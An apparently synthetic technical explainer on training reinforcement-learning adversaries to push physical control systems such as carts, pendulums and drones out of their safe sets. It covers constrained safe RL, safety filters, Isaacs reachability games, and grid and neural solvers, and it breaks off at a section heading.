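# Reinforcement learning that drives a control system out of its safe set

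## Keeping a system inside a safe set and driving it out

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its behaviour to collect more. Engineers use reinforcement learning to train controllers for robots, drones and vehicles. However well these machines do their jobs, they must stay within certain limits. A car must stay on the road, for example, and a robot arm must not hit the person beside it. Safe reinforcement learning trains a controller to keep the machine within such limits.

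In the reverse problem, an agent learns to push the machine past its limits, usually while a controller tries to keep it inside them. Testers train such agents in simulation, where a crash does no damage, to learn how a controller fails before anyone relies on it. Attackers can train them too.

### A cart and a wall

Take a cart that rolls along a straight track towards a wall. Two numbers describe it completely: the distance d left to the wall, in metres, and the speed v towards the wall, in metres per second. Together they make up the state, x. A motor speeds the cart up or brakes it by at most 2 m/s², and this acceleration is the control input, u. Something else, a gust or a passer-by's hand, also pushes the cart, by at most 0.5 m/s² in either direction. That push is the disturbance, w. The dynamics are the rule that turns the present state, input and disturbance into the next state. With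 a time step of 0.1 s, and with accelerations towards the wall counting as positive, the rule for the cart is

vₖ₊₁ = vₖ + 0.1 (uₖ + wₖ)

dₖ₊₁ = dₖ − 0.1 vₖ − 0.005 (uₖ + wₖ)

where k counts the steps. Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, write the general case as xₖ₊₁ = f(xₖ, uₖ, wₖ) and allow two readings of w. It can be random noise with a given distribution, or it can be an unknown quantity that stays within a bounded set. The second reading leaves room for an adversary, because it fixes how hard the pushes may be and leaves their pattern open.

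The limit for the cart is d ≥ 0. A simulator can let d go below zero, which represents a collision. A margin function g gives every state a number that is positive inside the limit and negative outside it, with a magnitude that grows with distance from the limit. Here, g(x) = d works. The safe set is all states with g(x) ≥ 0, and the failure set is all other states. An exit is the state's first departure from the safe set, and the exit time τ is the step at which it happens.

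A system can be inside its safe set and still be unable to avoid leaving it. At 3 m/s, with full braking and no push, the cart needs 3²/(2 × 2) = 2.25 m to stop. If it is 2 m from the wall, it has broken no limit, but no controller can stop it in time. The fundamental problem of safety-critical control, according to *Human-AI Safety* (2024), is that actions that break no limit now can lead to states from which failure is unavoidable. A push towards the wall throughout the stop reduces net braking to 1.5 m/s² and increases the stopping distance to 3 m, so a cart 2.6 m away can stop in time without the push but not with it. The robust safe set, which for the cart is smaller than the safe set, consists of the states from which some controller can keep the system inside the safe set forever against every admissible disturbance.

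These names vary between papers. In *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026) reserve "safe set" for a set in which some controller can keep the system, and they call the set of all states within the limits the "constraint set". The claim that a controller "stays in the safe set" may therefore be much stronger in one paper than in another. Sign conventions also vary, and Schoellig and colleagues write their constraints as g ≤ 0.

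### What a learning agent computes

A controller is a rule that takes the current state, or a measurement of it, and returns a control input. Reinforcement learning researchers call this rule a policy, written π. A policy may return a single action or a probability for each action. Choosing actions at random according to these probabilities is useful during training because it makes the agent try different actions.

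The reward r(x, u) scores each step. For a cart that has to deliver parts to a bench near the wall, the reward might be higher the closer the cart is to the bench. The agent tries to maximise the expected discounted sum of rewards over a run, E[Σ γᵏ r(xₖ, uₖ)], where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps ahead counts for 0.37 of the same reward now. *Bridging Control, Inference, Transport, and Thermodynamics* (2026) also interprets 1 − γ as the probability, at every step, that the agent permanently enters a "death" state with no reward. With γ = 0.99, the agent survives for 100 steps on average, or ten seconds for the cart. A collision one minute away then counts for about a quarter of one per cent as much as a collision now, which is a problem for anyone trying to prevent or find slow failures.

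Reinforcement learning uses estimates of future reward. The value function Vᵣ(x) is the expected discounted reward from state x onward under a given policy. The Q-function Q(x, u) is the same quantity when the agent first takes action u in state x and then follows the policy, so it can be used to rank the actions available in a state. The subscript r distinguishes Vᵣ from the safety value function V, which is the smallest margin that will occur from a state when the controller and the adversary both play optimally. Because Vᵣ sums reward over the whole run, it can be high even if a cart's margin falls to one centimetre along the way.

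Many current algorithms have two parts, usually both neural networks, which *Taxonomy and Trends in Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Control Systems* (2025) describes as the common basis of deep reinforcement learning. The actor is the policy. The critic estimates the value function. After each step the two share one number, the temporal-difference error

δ = r + γ Vᵣ(x′) − Vᵣ(x)

where x′ is the next state. Suppose the critic rated the current state at 5.0, the step earned 0.2, and the critic rates the next state at 5.5. With γ = 0.99 the error is 0.2 + 5.445 − 5.0 = 0.645, so the step went better than expected. As *From Classical to Quantum Reinforcement Learning and Its Applications in Quantum Control* (2026) sets out, the critic moves its estimate for the current state in the direction of the error, and the actor uses the same error to adjust the policy, here making the action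 it just took more likely.

Nothing in this loop refers to safety. It can train either a controller that keeps the system inside the safe set or an adversary that drives it out, depending on which behavior is rewarded and which input, u or w, the agent supplies.

### Two ways to require safety

The older formulation of safe reinforcement learning is the constrained Markov decision process. Alongside the reward it has a cost c(x, u), for instance 1 for every step outside the safe set and 0 otherwise, and it asks for the policy with the highest expected reward among those whose expected cumulative cost stays within a budget ξ:

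maximise E[Σ γᵏ r] subject to E[Σ γᵏ c] ≤ ξ

Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, say that limiting the cost sum is popular because this sum has the same structure as the reward sum. An algorithm can subtract λ times the cost from the reward and train as usual, raising λ when the policy's total cost is over budget and lowering it when the total is under.

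The budget applies to the average cost, so a controller can meet it even if it spends many steps beyond the limit in some runs. Suppose the budget is 1, without discounting. A controller that keeps the cart clear of the wall in 19 runs out of 20 and spends 20 steps beyond the limit in the other has an average cost of 1, which meets the budget. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* that even within a single run, an agent can break the limit at some steps and keep its total under the threshold. *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (2022) accordingly recommends the cumulative form for quantities such as total energy use, and a constraint at every step for avoiding accidents.

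That second form requires g(xₖ) ≥ 0 for all k. Zhao, He and colleagues (2023), in *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a robot holding a glass, which it may release only over a stable surface. A single violation breaks the glass, however well the robot behaves at other steps. *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* also constrains every step, but it bounds the expected cost, which still allows an occasional bad outcome. The strictest version in Wachi and colleagues' survey requires the constraint to hold at each step with probability one.

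A constraint between these two forms limits the probability of exit within a run of N steps, P(τ ≤ N) ≤ ξ. Testers often want this probability, but it is hard to optimise directly. Some researchers instead use an inequality given by Wachi and colleagues, which states that the probability of at least one unsafe step is no larger than the expected number of unsafe steps. An undiscounted budget of 0.05 expected unsafe steps per run therefore caps the exit probability at 5 per cent, but a budget of 1 or more gives no useful limit.

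The argument fails under discounting. With γ = 0.99, a single unsafe step at step 300, thirty seconds into a run, adds only 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.049, to the discounted total. If runs end at the collision, a controller that hits the wall at that step in every run still satisfies a discounted budget of 0.05. Judging a safety claim based on a constrained Markov decision process therefore requires knowing the discount factor as well as the budget.

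Because this cost is never negative, an expected sum of zero rules out any unsafe step, so the two forms coincide when the budget is zero. Training a policy to meet that budget is harder. Zhang and colleagues observe that using one weight λ for the whole state space tends to produce a policy that is too cautious in safe regions and still unsafe in dangerous ones. They train a network that assigns each state its own weight, and much of their paper deals with the oscillations that such networks cause.

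### Safety filters and control barrier functions

A learned policy does not have to ensure safety alone. A safety filter runs between the controller and the machine and changes any action that would put safety at risk. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes this arrangement. Wang and colleagues divide the filter into a monitor that tests the proposed action, a fallback policy that can keep the system safe, and a scheme for intervening. For the cart, the monitor could check whether the proposed acceleration would still leave room to stop, and the fallback would be full braking. The filter guarantees safety only if the cart starts in a state from which the fallback can keep it safe.

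One kind of test uses a control barrier function h, which is non-negative on a region where a controller can keep the system. The filter limits how fast h can fall, and the limit shrinks to zero at the region's edge: dh/dt ≥ −α(h), where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The filter chooses the input closest to the controller's proposal that satisfies this condition. For a cart moving towards the wall, h(x) = d − v²/3 works because v²/3 is the stopping distance against the worst push. With α(h) = h and a speed of 3 m/s, the filter allows acceleration of up to 1 m/s² at 9 m from the wall, requires braking of at least 1.5 m/s² at 4 m, and requires full braking at 3 m.

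All of this assumes pushes of no more than 0.5 m/s² and accurate measurements of d and v. *Physical AI* (2026) lists fresh state estimates, feasible corrective actions and a fallback for failed optimisation among the things a filter needs besides correct mathematics. A tester trying to drive a filtered system out of its safe set has reason to start with these requirements.

### Three versions of the reverse problem

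In its simplest form, the agent's aim in every version is to maximize the exit probability P(τ ≤ N). The versions differ in the input the agent supplies and in its opponent.

In the simplest version, the agent is the only controller and chooses u directly. For the bare cart the problem is trivial, since full acceleration reaches the wall from any starting point given enough time. It becomes nontrivial when the machine is hard to drive out of the safe set, for example because its motor is weak or its design naturally returns it to rest, or when a safety filter corrects the agent's proposals before they reach the motor. The filter then counts as part of the dynamics f, and the agent must find a sequence of proposals that leads to a collision despite the corrections.

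Testers more often have a finished controller and want to know what can upset it. Here the agent supplies the disturbance w and the controller π is fixed. "Fixed" means that the rule does not change; the controller still responds to whatever state it meets. Putting the rule into the dynamics gives

xₖ₊₁ = f(xₖ, π(xₖ), wₖ)

and what remains is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with w as the action. Standard algorithms apply without modification.

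Suppose a controller is designed without allowing for pushes on the cart. It lets the cart approach at 3 m/s and brakes fully from 2.45 m from the wall, which is the stopping distance without pushes plus 20 cm. If the pushes are drawn independently and uniformly from the admissible range, they largely cancel, and about 2 runs in 100 end in a collision. An adversary that pushes towards the wall at 0.5 m/s² for the whole stop causes a collision in every run, at roughly 1.3 m/s. Its pushes are no stronger than those the random test could have drawn, and they cause more collisions only because they all act in the same direction.

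A disturbance can also be an error in what the agent observes, rather than a force. *Certifying Safety in Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Perturbation Attacks* (2022) considers an adversary that adds such errors to cause a safety violation within a finite number of steps. If the distance sensor read 30 cm too long, the same cart would brake at 2.15 m and hit the wall without being pushed.

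The adversary's goal also needs to be stated exactly, because lowering the controller's reward and forcing the system out of its safe set are different aims. A push that holds the cart back from the bench lowers the controller's reward but makes a collision less likely. *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees* (2026) models outside agents, such as surrounding drivers, as an adversary with its own policy, because drivers react strategically rather than like random noise. The paper notes that such an adversary can focus on breaking constraints.

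In the hardest version, the controller is retrained against the disturbances that made it fail while the adversary looks for new ones, and the two policies improve together. This is a two-player zero-sum game in which the controller tries to raise the smallest margin and the adversary tries to lower it. *Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Disturbances* (2023) trains both sides this way on classic control tasks. Its controller had no violations under the learned worst-case disturbances, while the methods it was compared with violated the limits substantially. This is a good result against the adversary that training produced, but that adversary may not have been the strongest possible.

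*A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (Rao, Jayanth and colleagues, 2026) lets the disturbance depend on the controller's action as well as on the state, so the controller has to pick the action whose worst possible disturbance does the least harm. Keeping the system inside the safe set under these conditions is a severe test of a controller. An exit that happens only because the disturbance depends on the action is less alarming, since a real gust of wind does not depend on what the motor is about to do.

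If a system leaves its safe set under a fixed controller, a different controller might keep it inside. For example, the steady push stops working if the calm-day cart learns to brake from 3.2 m. But if the system leaves under optimal play by both sides, the exit results from the machine and the admissible disturbances, so retraining the controller cannot prevent it.

### How the two problems differ

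A controller keeps a system safe if g(xₖ) ≥ 0 at every step k for every admissible sequence of disturbances. An adversary can disprove safety by finding one admissible sequence that makes g(xₖ) negative at one step. If a tester records that sequence, anyone with the same simulator can replay it and confirm that the system leaves the safe set. Runs that stay inside the set can't confirm safety in the same way, however many there are, because each run covers only one sequence and stops at a finite time.

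To prove safety, researchers look for a region inside the safe set where, from every state, the controller's action leads to another state in the region under any admissible disturbance. A system that starts in this region therefore stays in it indefinitely. According to Wang and colleagues, this approach replaces a condition on whole trajectories with a condition on single states, which is much easier to check. A control barrier function is one way to express such a condition.

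Learning errors also do more harm when the goal is to keep a system inside the safe set than when it is to drive it out. Zhao and colleagues discuss a method, Unrolling Safety Layer, that reached zero violations on several benchmarks after training, but its formal guarantee requires the learned cost function to be perfect, which is hard to prove. Rao and colleagues analyze convergence for finite sets of states and actions, but their experiments use neural networks on continuous tasks and report near-zero violations, a weaker result than the theorem's. A badly trained adversary misses exits and wastes computing time, but the exits it does find are still valid, at least in the simulator, because their validity doesn't depend on the critic.

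Safe reinforcement learning is hardest during exploration. An agent learns the consequences of a collision by colliding, and on real hardware even one collision may be unacceptable. Zhao and colleagues distinguish methods that promise safety only after training has converged from methods that keep every intermediate policy safe. Some of the latter pull the policy back whenever it leaves a region already known to be safe, which requires considerable prior knowledge of the system. Others start from a safe policy and enlarge the region as data come in, which requires less knowledge but makes exploration even more cautious. An adversary in simulation can crash the cart a million times without harm, and each crash is a success it can learn from. However, against a good controller it may go a very long time without causing one.

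Safe reinforcement learning looks for the lowest exit probability and the adversary looks for the highest, and the two need not sum to one. Suppose the agent is the only controller. In 10 per cent of runs, the brakes and motor jam and the cart rolls into the wall whatever the agent does. In another 30 per cent, a catch on the track stops the cart whatever the agent does. The agent's choices decide the remaining 60 per cent. The most careful policy then has an exit probability of 0.1 and the most destructive one 0.7, which sum to 0.8. In general, if a share *a* of runs ends in an exit regardless of the agent's choices and a share *b* stays inside regardless, the lowest exit probability is *a* and the highest is 1 − *b*. They sum to 1 + *a* − *b*, which equals one only when *a* = *b*.

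The lowest exit probability and the highest probability of staying inside, here 0.1 and 0.9, sum to one because they describe the same policy. The highest exit probability comes from a different policy and needs its own calculation. Both calculations work backwards from the failure set, where the exit probability is 1, averaging over chance at each earlier state, but one takes the smallest result over the available actions and the other takes the largest. A tester who knows that the best policy stays inside 90 per cent of the time still has to train the adversary separately to find out how bad the worst one is. The range can be wide even when the controller is held fixed. The calm-day controller has an exit probability of 0 if the pushes always point away from the wall, about 0.02 if they are random, and 1 if an adversary chooses them.

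## Working out where an exit can be forced

When an adversary drives a cart into a wall, the controller may have braked badly, or the cart may have started in a state from which no controller could have avoided the crash. To tell these cases apart, a tester needs to know the states from which the adversary can force an exit. The theory of two-player games defines these states exactly, and a computer can find them for small systems.

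### Two players and one target

The game in *A Differential Game With One Target and Two Players* (Cardaliaguet, 1994) has two players, Ursula and Victor, who act on the same system at every moment. Ursula wants the state to reach a target, and Victor wants it to stay out forever. In this report, the target is the failure set, Ursula is the adversary and Victor is the controller. The target is open, meaning it does not include its boundary, which fits the convention that a state with g(x) = 0 is still safe.

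Each player has a winning region, the set of starting states from which that player can win whatever the other does. Victor wins from a state if he has a strategy that avoids the target for all time. Ursula wins if she has a strategy that brings the state to some fixed depth inside the target, not just to its edge, before some fixed deadline. Strategies may respond to the opponent's past and present inputs but not to future ones.

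Cardaliaguet proves that every state outside the target belongs to exactly one of the two winning regions. Victor's region is the robust safe set. From every other state within the limits, the adversary has a strategy that is guaranteed to force an exit. The proof assumes bounded inputs, dynamics that vary smoothly enough with the state, a controller input that enters the dynamics linearly, and a condition on the order of play, described below.

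Both regions are easy to calculate for a cart that starts at position 0 and moves at speed v towards a wall at position 1. The controller can accelerate or brake at up to 1, and the adversary can push at up to 0.4 in either direction. With full braking and no push, the cart stops within a distance of v²/2, so above v = √2, or 1.414, it hits the wall even if the adversary does nothing. A steady push towards the wall reduces net braking to 0.6 and lengthens the stopping distance to v²/1.2. The adversary can therefore force a collision at any starting speed above √1.2, or 1.095, and at lower speeds the controller can always prevent one. At distance d from the wall, the boundary between the two regions is v² = 1.2d.

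Cardaliaguet calls a line like this a barrier. A cart 0.3 from the wall at a speed of 0.6 is exactly on the line. If the controller brakes fully against a full push, v² stays equal to 1.2d as distance and speed shrink, and the cart comes to rest just touching the wall. The state crosses into the adversary's region if the controller brakes less than fully, and into the controller's region if the adversary eases off instead. Isaacs, an early author on such games, called these surfaces semi-permeable because each player can block the crossing that would hurt them.

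In general, let n be a vector that points straight out of the controller's region at a smooth part of the barrier. The outward speed of the state is n · f, where f is the state's rate of change. On the barrier, the highest outward speed that the adversary can secure against the controller's best reply is zero. For corners of the barrier, where n is not defined, Cardaliaguet proves the weaker result that Ursula can hold the state as close to the barrier as she likes for some length of time, however Victor plays his winning strategy. Just inside the barrier is a good place for a tester to start runs, because even a small lapse by the controller there loses the game.

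### Who sees the other's move

Knowing the opponent's current input can decide a game. *Remarks and Errata*, a 2019 supplement to a paper by Margellos and Lygeros, gives a very small example:

dx/dt = u + w, with u and w both between −1 and 1

Whether the adversary can force an exit can depend on which player sees the other's choice before moving. In one example, the safe set is the single point {0} and the state changes at rate u + w, where the controller chooses u and the adversary chooses w. If the controller sees w first, it plays u = −w and the state never moves. If the adversary sees u first, it plays w = u, or w = 1 when u is zero. The rate is then 2u or 1, which is never zero, so the state leaves the set at once.

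Cardaliaguet's stricter definition resolves this conflict by requiring the adversary to reach a fixed depth by a fixed deadline to win. Against an adversary that copies its input, the controller can choose u = 0.001. The state then drifts at 0.002 and takes 50 time units to move a distance of 0.1. With a small enough u, the controller can keep the state within any given distance of zero for any given time, so the point belongs to the controller. Cardaliaguet proves that the controller has such an answer to every strategy of the adversary's, from every state in the controller's region.

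The result depends on Isaacs' condition. For every state and every direction, the speed in that direction must be the same whether the controller or the adversary chooses first, provided both choose optimally. According to *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (2017), the condition holds when the control and the disturbance enter the dynamics separately, as they do for the cart. Full braking is the best reply to any push, and a full push is the best reply to any braking, so the order in which they choose doesn't matter.

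Real controllers usually see only the state, so they can lose a game they would win if they also saw the adversary's input w. The supplement's second example is dx/dt = u + (1 + |x|)w, with the same input limits, and the controller has to keep x between −1 and 1. The players are equally strong at x = 0, and the adversary is stronger everywhere else. If the state starts at 0, a controller that sees w can cancel it and keep the state there forever. A controller that sees only the state must commit to some u at 0, so the adversary can push in the same direction, move the state off 0 and then drive it out of the safe range. The point 0 is therefore in the discriminating kernel, even though no controller that sees only the state can hold the system there. Such points often take up no volume in the state space, so according to the supplement they are not a practical concern for numerical work.

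### Solving the game on a grid

Computers work in time steps, and in discrete time the game has a compact equation. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions*, call it the Isaacs equation:

V(x) = min{ g(x), max over u of min over w of V(f(x, u, w)) }

The smallest margin from state x on, V(x), is the lower of the present margin and the smallest margin from the next state on. The controller picks u to maximize V at the next state, and the adversary then picks w to minimize it. The robust safe set consists of the states with V(x) ≥ 0. The adversary can force an exit from any state where V(x) is negative.

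Oh and colleagues point out that this order lets the disturbance react to the control at every step. Cardaliaguet's discriminating kernel instead gives the controller the advantage of reacting to the disturbance, so an exit that the adversary can force under those rules is stronger evidence.

*Reachability-Based Safety Guarantees using Efficient Initializations* (2019) outlines the usual way to solve such a game. The computer lays a grid over the state space and sets V equal to the margin function at every grid point. It then updates V backwards in time until the values stop changing. For each grid point, an update in discrete time involves these steps:

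1. For each pair of inputs u and w from a finite list, compute the next state and read V there, interpolating between neighbouring grid points.
2. For each u, keep the lowest value over all w.
3. Keep the highest of these values over all u.
4. Store this number or g(x), whichever is lower, as the new V(x).

After k passes over the grid, V(x) is the smallest margin that the adversary can force within k steps. For the cart at position 0 with a speed of 0.9 and a time step of 0.5, V starts at 1 and falls to 0.625, 0.4 and 0.325 over three passes, if interpolation adds no error. It then stays at 0.325 because the cart has stopped that far from the wall. At a speed of 1.3, V starts at 1 and falls to 0.425, 0, −0.275 and −0.4. This state still looks safe after two passes, but the third shows that it is lost. Values never rise from one pass to the next, so a computation that stops early may label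 lost states as safe.

The cart is simple enough to check against a formula. V = d − v²/1.2 when the cart is moving towards the wall, and V = d otherwise. At a speed of 1.3, the formula gives −0.408. The computed value is −0.4 because the computation samples the margin only every half time unit.

The starting values matter because the equation has more than one solution. If g is never below −5 on the grid, for example, then V = −5 everywhere also satisfies it, and every state would count as lost. An iteration that starts from g moves downwards and stops at the correct solution, which is the highest. *Contract2Reach* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) explains that the update is not a contraction, meaning that it does not always bring two candidate functions closer together by a fixed factor. A contraction has exactly one solution and reaches it from any start. Many learning methods therefore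 solve a discounted version of the equation, although this gives a somewhat different V.

A yes or no at each grid point is enough if only the winning regions are needed. Cardaliaguet, Quincampoix and Saint-Pierre (1994), in *Some algorithms for differential games with two players and one target*, start with all grid points within the limits. They delete every point at which the adversary has an input that the controller cannot answer by moving to a remaining point, and they repeat this until a pass deletes no points. On a finite grid, this ends after finitely many passes.

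To allow for discretisation error, Cardaliaguet and colleagues enlarge the set of states that the system can reach in one step. The computed region therefore contains the controller's true region and shrinks towards it as the time step and grid spacing go to zero. The adversary can certainly force an exit from any deleted state, but it may also be able to force one from a remaining state near the edge. The result can therefore be used directly as evidence of forced exits but not as proof of safety.

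### A survival game on the logistic map

*Two-Player Yorke's Game of Survival in Chaotic Transients* (Alfaro, Capeáns and Sanjuán, 2025) solves a game of this kind for a chaotic system, in which tiny changes to the state soon lead to completely different behaviour. The state is a single number x, and the next state is 4.5x(1 − x) plus the inputs of both players. The controller tries to keep x between 0 and 1. If neither player intervenes, any x between 1/3 and 2/3 goes above 1 at the next step, and almost every other starting value in the range leaves it later.

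In one of the games studied by Alfaro and colleagues, the adversary's input is at most 0.016 and the controller's is at most 0.038. The controller moves second, so it can cancel whatever the adversary does and still have 0.022 to spare. The first pass of the deletion procedure removes the points between 0.349 and 0.651, from which the next state overshoots 1 by more than the controller can correct. The second removes the points between 0.091 and 0.168 and their mirror images between 0.832 and 0.909, which land too deep inside the first gap. The third removes four intervals, each less than 0.016 wide. A fourth pass changes nothing, because the controller can always steer to one side of such a narrow gap. This agrees with the paper, which reports convergence after three iterations. The controller can keep the system inside the interval from about 49.5 per cent of it, although without any inputs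 the system would eventually leave from almost every starting point.

The order of play matters here because the steps are finite. The leftmost piece of the controller's region runs from 0 to 0.026. The controller can be sure of landing in that piece if it moves second, but not if it moves first, because the adversary can then shift the result by 0.016 either way, and that total spread of 0.032 is wider than the piece.

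Alfaro and colleagues also compare three orders of play, with limits of 0.015 for the adversary and 0.040 for the controller. When one player sees the other's move, every starting point is a certain win for one of them. When they move simultaneously, some starting points are a certain win for neither, and the outcome depends on the moves they choose. Either player would gain exactly this undecided share of starting points by seeing the other's move. For many pairs of limits this share is zero, so seeing the other's move doesn't change who can win.

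The winning regions can also be very intricate. When the limits leave the controller barely any starting points from which it can win, Alfaro and colleagues find patterns that repeat at smaller and smaller scales. Testing a few starting points in such a system reveals little about the points between them.

### Failures of the machine and failures of the controller

Three versions of the equation help to explain why a system left its safe set. One has no adversary at all. In *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* it has the form V(x) = min{ g(x), max over u of V(f(x, u)) }, and where its solution is negative, every controller fails even without a disturbance. The Isaacs equation adds an adversary and allows the controller to play optimally. The third version keeps the adversary but replaces the optimal controller with the actual one, π:

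Vπ(x) = min{ g(x), min over w of Vπ(f(x, π(x), w)) }

Oh and colleagues carry out this kind of calculation for a pendulum balanced upright, which fails if it leans more than 60 degrees. They freeze the controller's action at each grid state and compute the worst disturbance for that controller. They start 20 runs near the edge of the region where the controller is meant to keep the pendulum. None of the three controllers tested this way fails in any run.

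The three equations give three different speeds for the cart. If the controller never brakes harder than 0.7, its net braking against the adversary's full push is at most 0.3. The cart then needs a distance of v²/0.6 to stop, so the adversary can force it into the wall from any starting speed above √0.6, or about 0.775.

| Starting speed | Full braking against full push | Braking at 0.7 against full push | Cause of the exit |
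|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.775 | Stops | Stops | No exit |
| 0.775 to 1.095 | Stops | Hits the wall | The controller |
| 1.095 to 1.414 | Hits the wall | Hits the wall | A push that no controller can overcome |
| Above 1.414 | Hits the wall, even without a push | Hits the wall | The starting speed |

Under the weaker controller, a cart with a starting speed of 0.9 is at position 0.9t − 0.15t² after time t. It reaches the wall when t = (0.9 − √0.21)/0.3, or about 1.47, at a speed of 0.46. Full braking against the same push would have stopped the cart after 1.5 time units, 0.325 short of the wall.

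The value function also shows when the adversary became able to force an exit. Along this run, V starts at 0.325 and reaches zero at t = 0.84, when the cart is 0.35 from the wall and moving at 0.65. Until then, switching to full braking would have kept the cart from hitting the wall whatever the adversary did. From t = 1.17, the cart would hit the wall even if it braked fully and the push stopped. A tester who examines only the last moments before the impact will see a controller that can no longer avoid the wall and miss the mistake that needs correcting, which happened earlier, while V was still positive.

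The controller can still be at fault for a crash when V is negative at the start. If the cart starts at a speed of 1.3 and nobody pushes it, the weaker controller needs a distance of 1.21 to stop, so the cart hits the wall. Full braking would have stopped it within 0.85, even though no controller can guarantee safety from that speed against the full push. To find out whether a better controller would have kept the cart safe in a given run, the tester has to replay the recorded disturbance with that controller.

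Whether a collision is avoidable also depends on how large a disturbance is allowed. If the push can be at most 0.2, the limit for full braking rises from 1.095 to √1.6, or 1.265. A collision from a speed of 1.2 is therefore unavoidable under the larger bound but the controller's fault under the smaller one. Anyone who attributes a failure to the machine has to justify the bound as well as the calculation.

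### Systems too large for a grid

The number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of state variables. At 100 points per variable, the cart, which has two variables, needs 10,000 points. A system with six variables needs 10¹², and one with 13 needs 10²⁶. Every pass has to visit every point and try many pairs of inputs there. *MADR* (Teoh, Tonkens and colleagues, 2025) puts the practical limit at fewer than six state variables, and the drone model in that paper has 13.

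A neural network can approximate V without a grid. *Estimation-Aware Reachability* (2026) describes DeepReach, a method that several later solvers extend. Its network takes a state and a time and returns an estimate of V. In continuous time, the Isaacs equation relates V's rate of change over time to its slope in each direction of the state space. Training samples random states and times and reduces the residual, the amount by which the network violates this equation. It doesn't require a known solution, and the computation required depends mainly on how complicated V is rather than on the number of variables.

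A small residual does not guarantee the right answer. For example, suppose a function on the interval from 0 to 1 must be zero at both ends and have a slope of 1 or −1 everywhere except at its corners. A single tent of height 0.5 meets these conditions, and so does a row of tiny saw teeth. Random sampling almost never hits the corners, so it cannot distinguish the two. The Isaacs equation in continuous time has spurious solutions of the same kind. Its correct solution, called the viscosity solution, is the value of the game.

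Jimenez, Tejerina-Pérez and colleagues (2026), in *Low Residuals, Wrong Value*, tested whether networks settle on the wrong solution. In their game, a pursuer with a speed of 1.2 chases an evader with a speed of 1, and V is the time to capture, for which they have an exact formula. They trained four kinds of network, each ten times in each of one, two and four dimensions. A standard network with periodic inputs reached small residuals but the wrong solution in all 30 runs. In the median run in four dimensions, it was within 5 per cent of the true value on only 16 per cent of states. A network that also received the distance between the players was right in all 30 runs.

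In this game the spurious solutions are never larger than V, so they predict earlier captures than the pursuer can achieve. A tester who trusted one could report exits that no adversary can force. Jimenez and colleagues detect the error by checking the network for valleys that the true V cannot have. This check requires the equation to be convex in the slope of V, which is not the case in many games.

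MADR, the method of Teoh and colleagues, adds evidence from simulated play to DeepReach's training. It picks a random state and time and has the adversary follow the policy implied by the current network, pushing in the direction that lowers V fastest. It then samples 100 control sequences, keeps the one with the largest minimum margin, and samples again around it, for ten rounds. That margin becomes a training target for V at the starting state. If the simulated run is shorter than the game, MADR uses the network's estimate at the end of the run to account for the rest. For a second set of targets, the controller follows the network and MADR searches for the most damaging disturbance. The final network fits both sets of targets and the equation.

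MADR took 4.2 hours to train on one graphics card for a drone that has to avoid a pillar in worst-case wind, compared with 1.7 hours for DeepReach alone. MADR kept the drone safe in 98.9 per cent of 100,000 simulated flights, compared with 86.6 per cent for ISAACS, which trains a controller and an adversary together by actor-critic learning.

Teoh and colleagues compared three methods with a grid solution on a pursuit game between two wheeled robots, with six state variables in total. In the part of the state space they examined, the evader cannot avoid capture from 7.51 per cent of states. MADR's estimate was 7.82 per cent, DeepReach's was 4.60 and ISAACS's was 0.37. The paper also reports overlaps with the grid solution of 0.997, 0.969 and 0.928 for the three methods, and describes them as a measure of how well each recovers the unsafe region. But a region of 7.82 per cent can overlap one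 of 7.51 per cent by at most 0.96, and the reported figures match the overlap of the safe regions instead. ISAACS scores 0.928 on that measure despite missing nearly all the states from which capture can be forced, so the unsafe volumes are more informative here.

Teoh and colleagues also played the methods against each other from 100 starting states that are only just safe for the evader, according to the grid solution. In principle, the evader could escape from all of them, so every capture was due to its own mistakes. The grid solution's pursuer caught the MADR evader in 17 per cent of runs, the ISAACS evader in 60 per cent and the DeepReach evader in 71 per cent. It also caught the grid solution's own evader in 10 per cent, which suggests that the grid solution is not exact so close to the barrier. MADR's pursuer was nearly as strong, catching the ISAACS evader in 55 per cent of runs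 and the DeepReach evader in 58 per cent.

In a game between evenly matched vehicles, a pursuer cannot force a capture from most states, and V is then of little use in guiding it. Teoh and colleagues therefore add a rule that keeps the pursuer close to the evader until a capture becomes possible. On real robots, the MADR pursuer took an average of 84 seconds to capture the grid solution's evader without this rule and 37 seconds with it. The grid solution's pursuer took 31 seconds and DeepReach's took 355. These averages cover only six starting positions.

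A pursuit between two drones had 20 state variables and no grid solution to compare with. Each pursuer caught the MADR evader in at most 7 of 100 runs and the DeepReach evader in 8 to 11. These results rank the methods but don't show how many of the captures were avoidable. Teoh and colleagues leave error bounds and formal safety guarantees to future work.

A method can have a good average score and still make errors at the barrier, even where a reference solution exists. Lee and colleagues compared neural solvers on a problem with 40 state variables and no adversary, for which they could compute the true boundary. MPC-DeepReach, the single-player method on which MADR builds, had the best overall scores. The overlap between its predicted safe set and the set its controller actually kept safe was 0.983, and 0.25 per cent of the states it classified as safe were unsafe. But when Lee and colleagues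 examined 100 two-dimensional slices through the state space, its predicted boundary had the wrong number of curves on 72 and was missing on 9. Their own method, Contract2Reach, produced a boundary on every slice and had the wrong number of curves on 27, but it wrongly classified more states as safe, 3.04 per cent. The slices with missing boundaries occupy a negligible share of the 40-dimensional space, so uniform random sampling rarely tests them, but an adversary that searches for exits could steer the system there.

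## Choosing what the adversary is rewarded for

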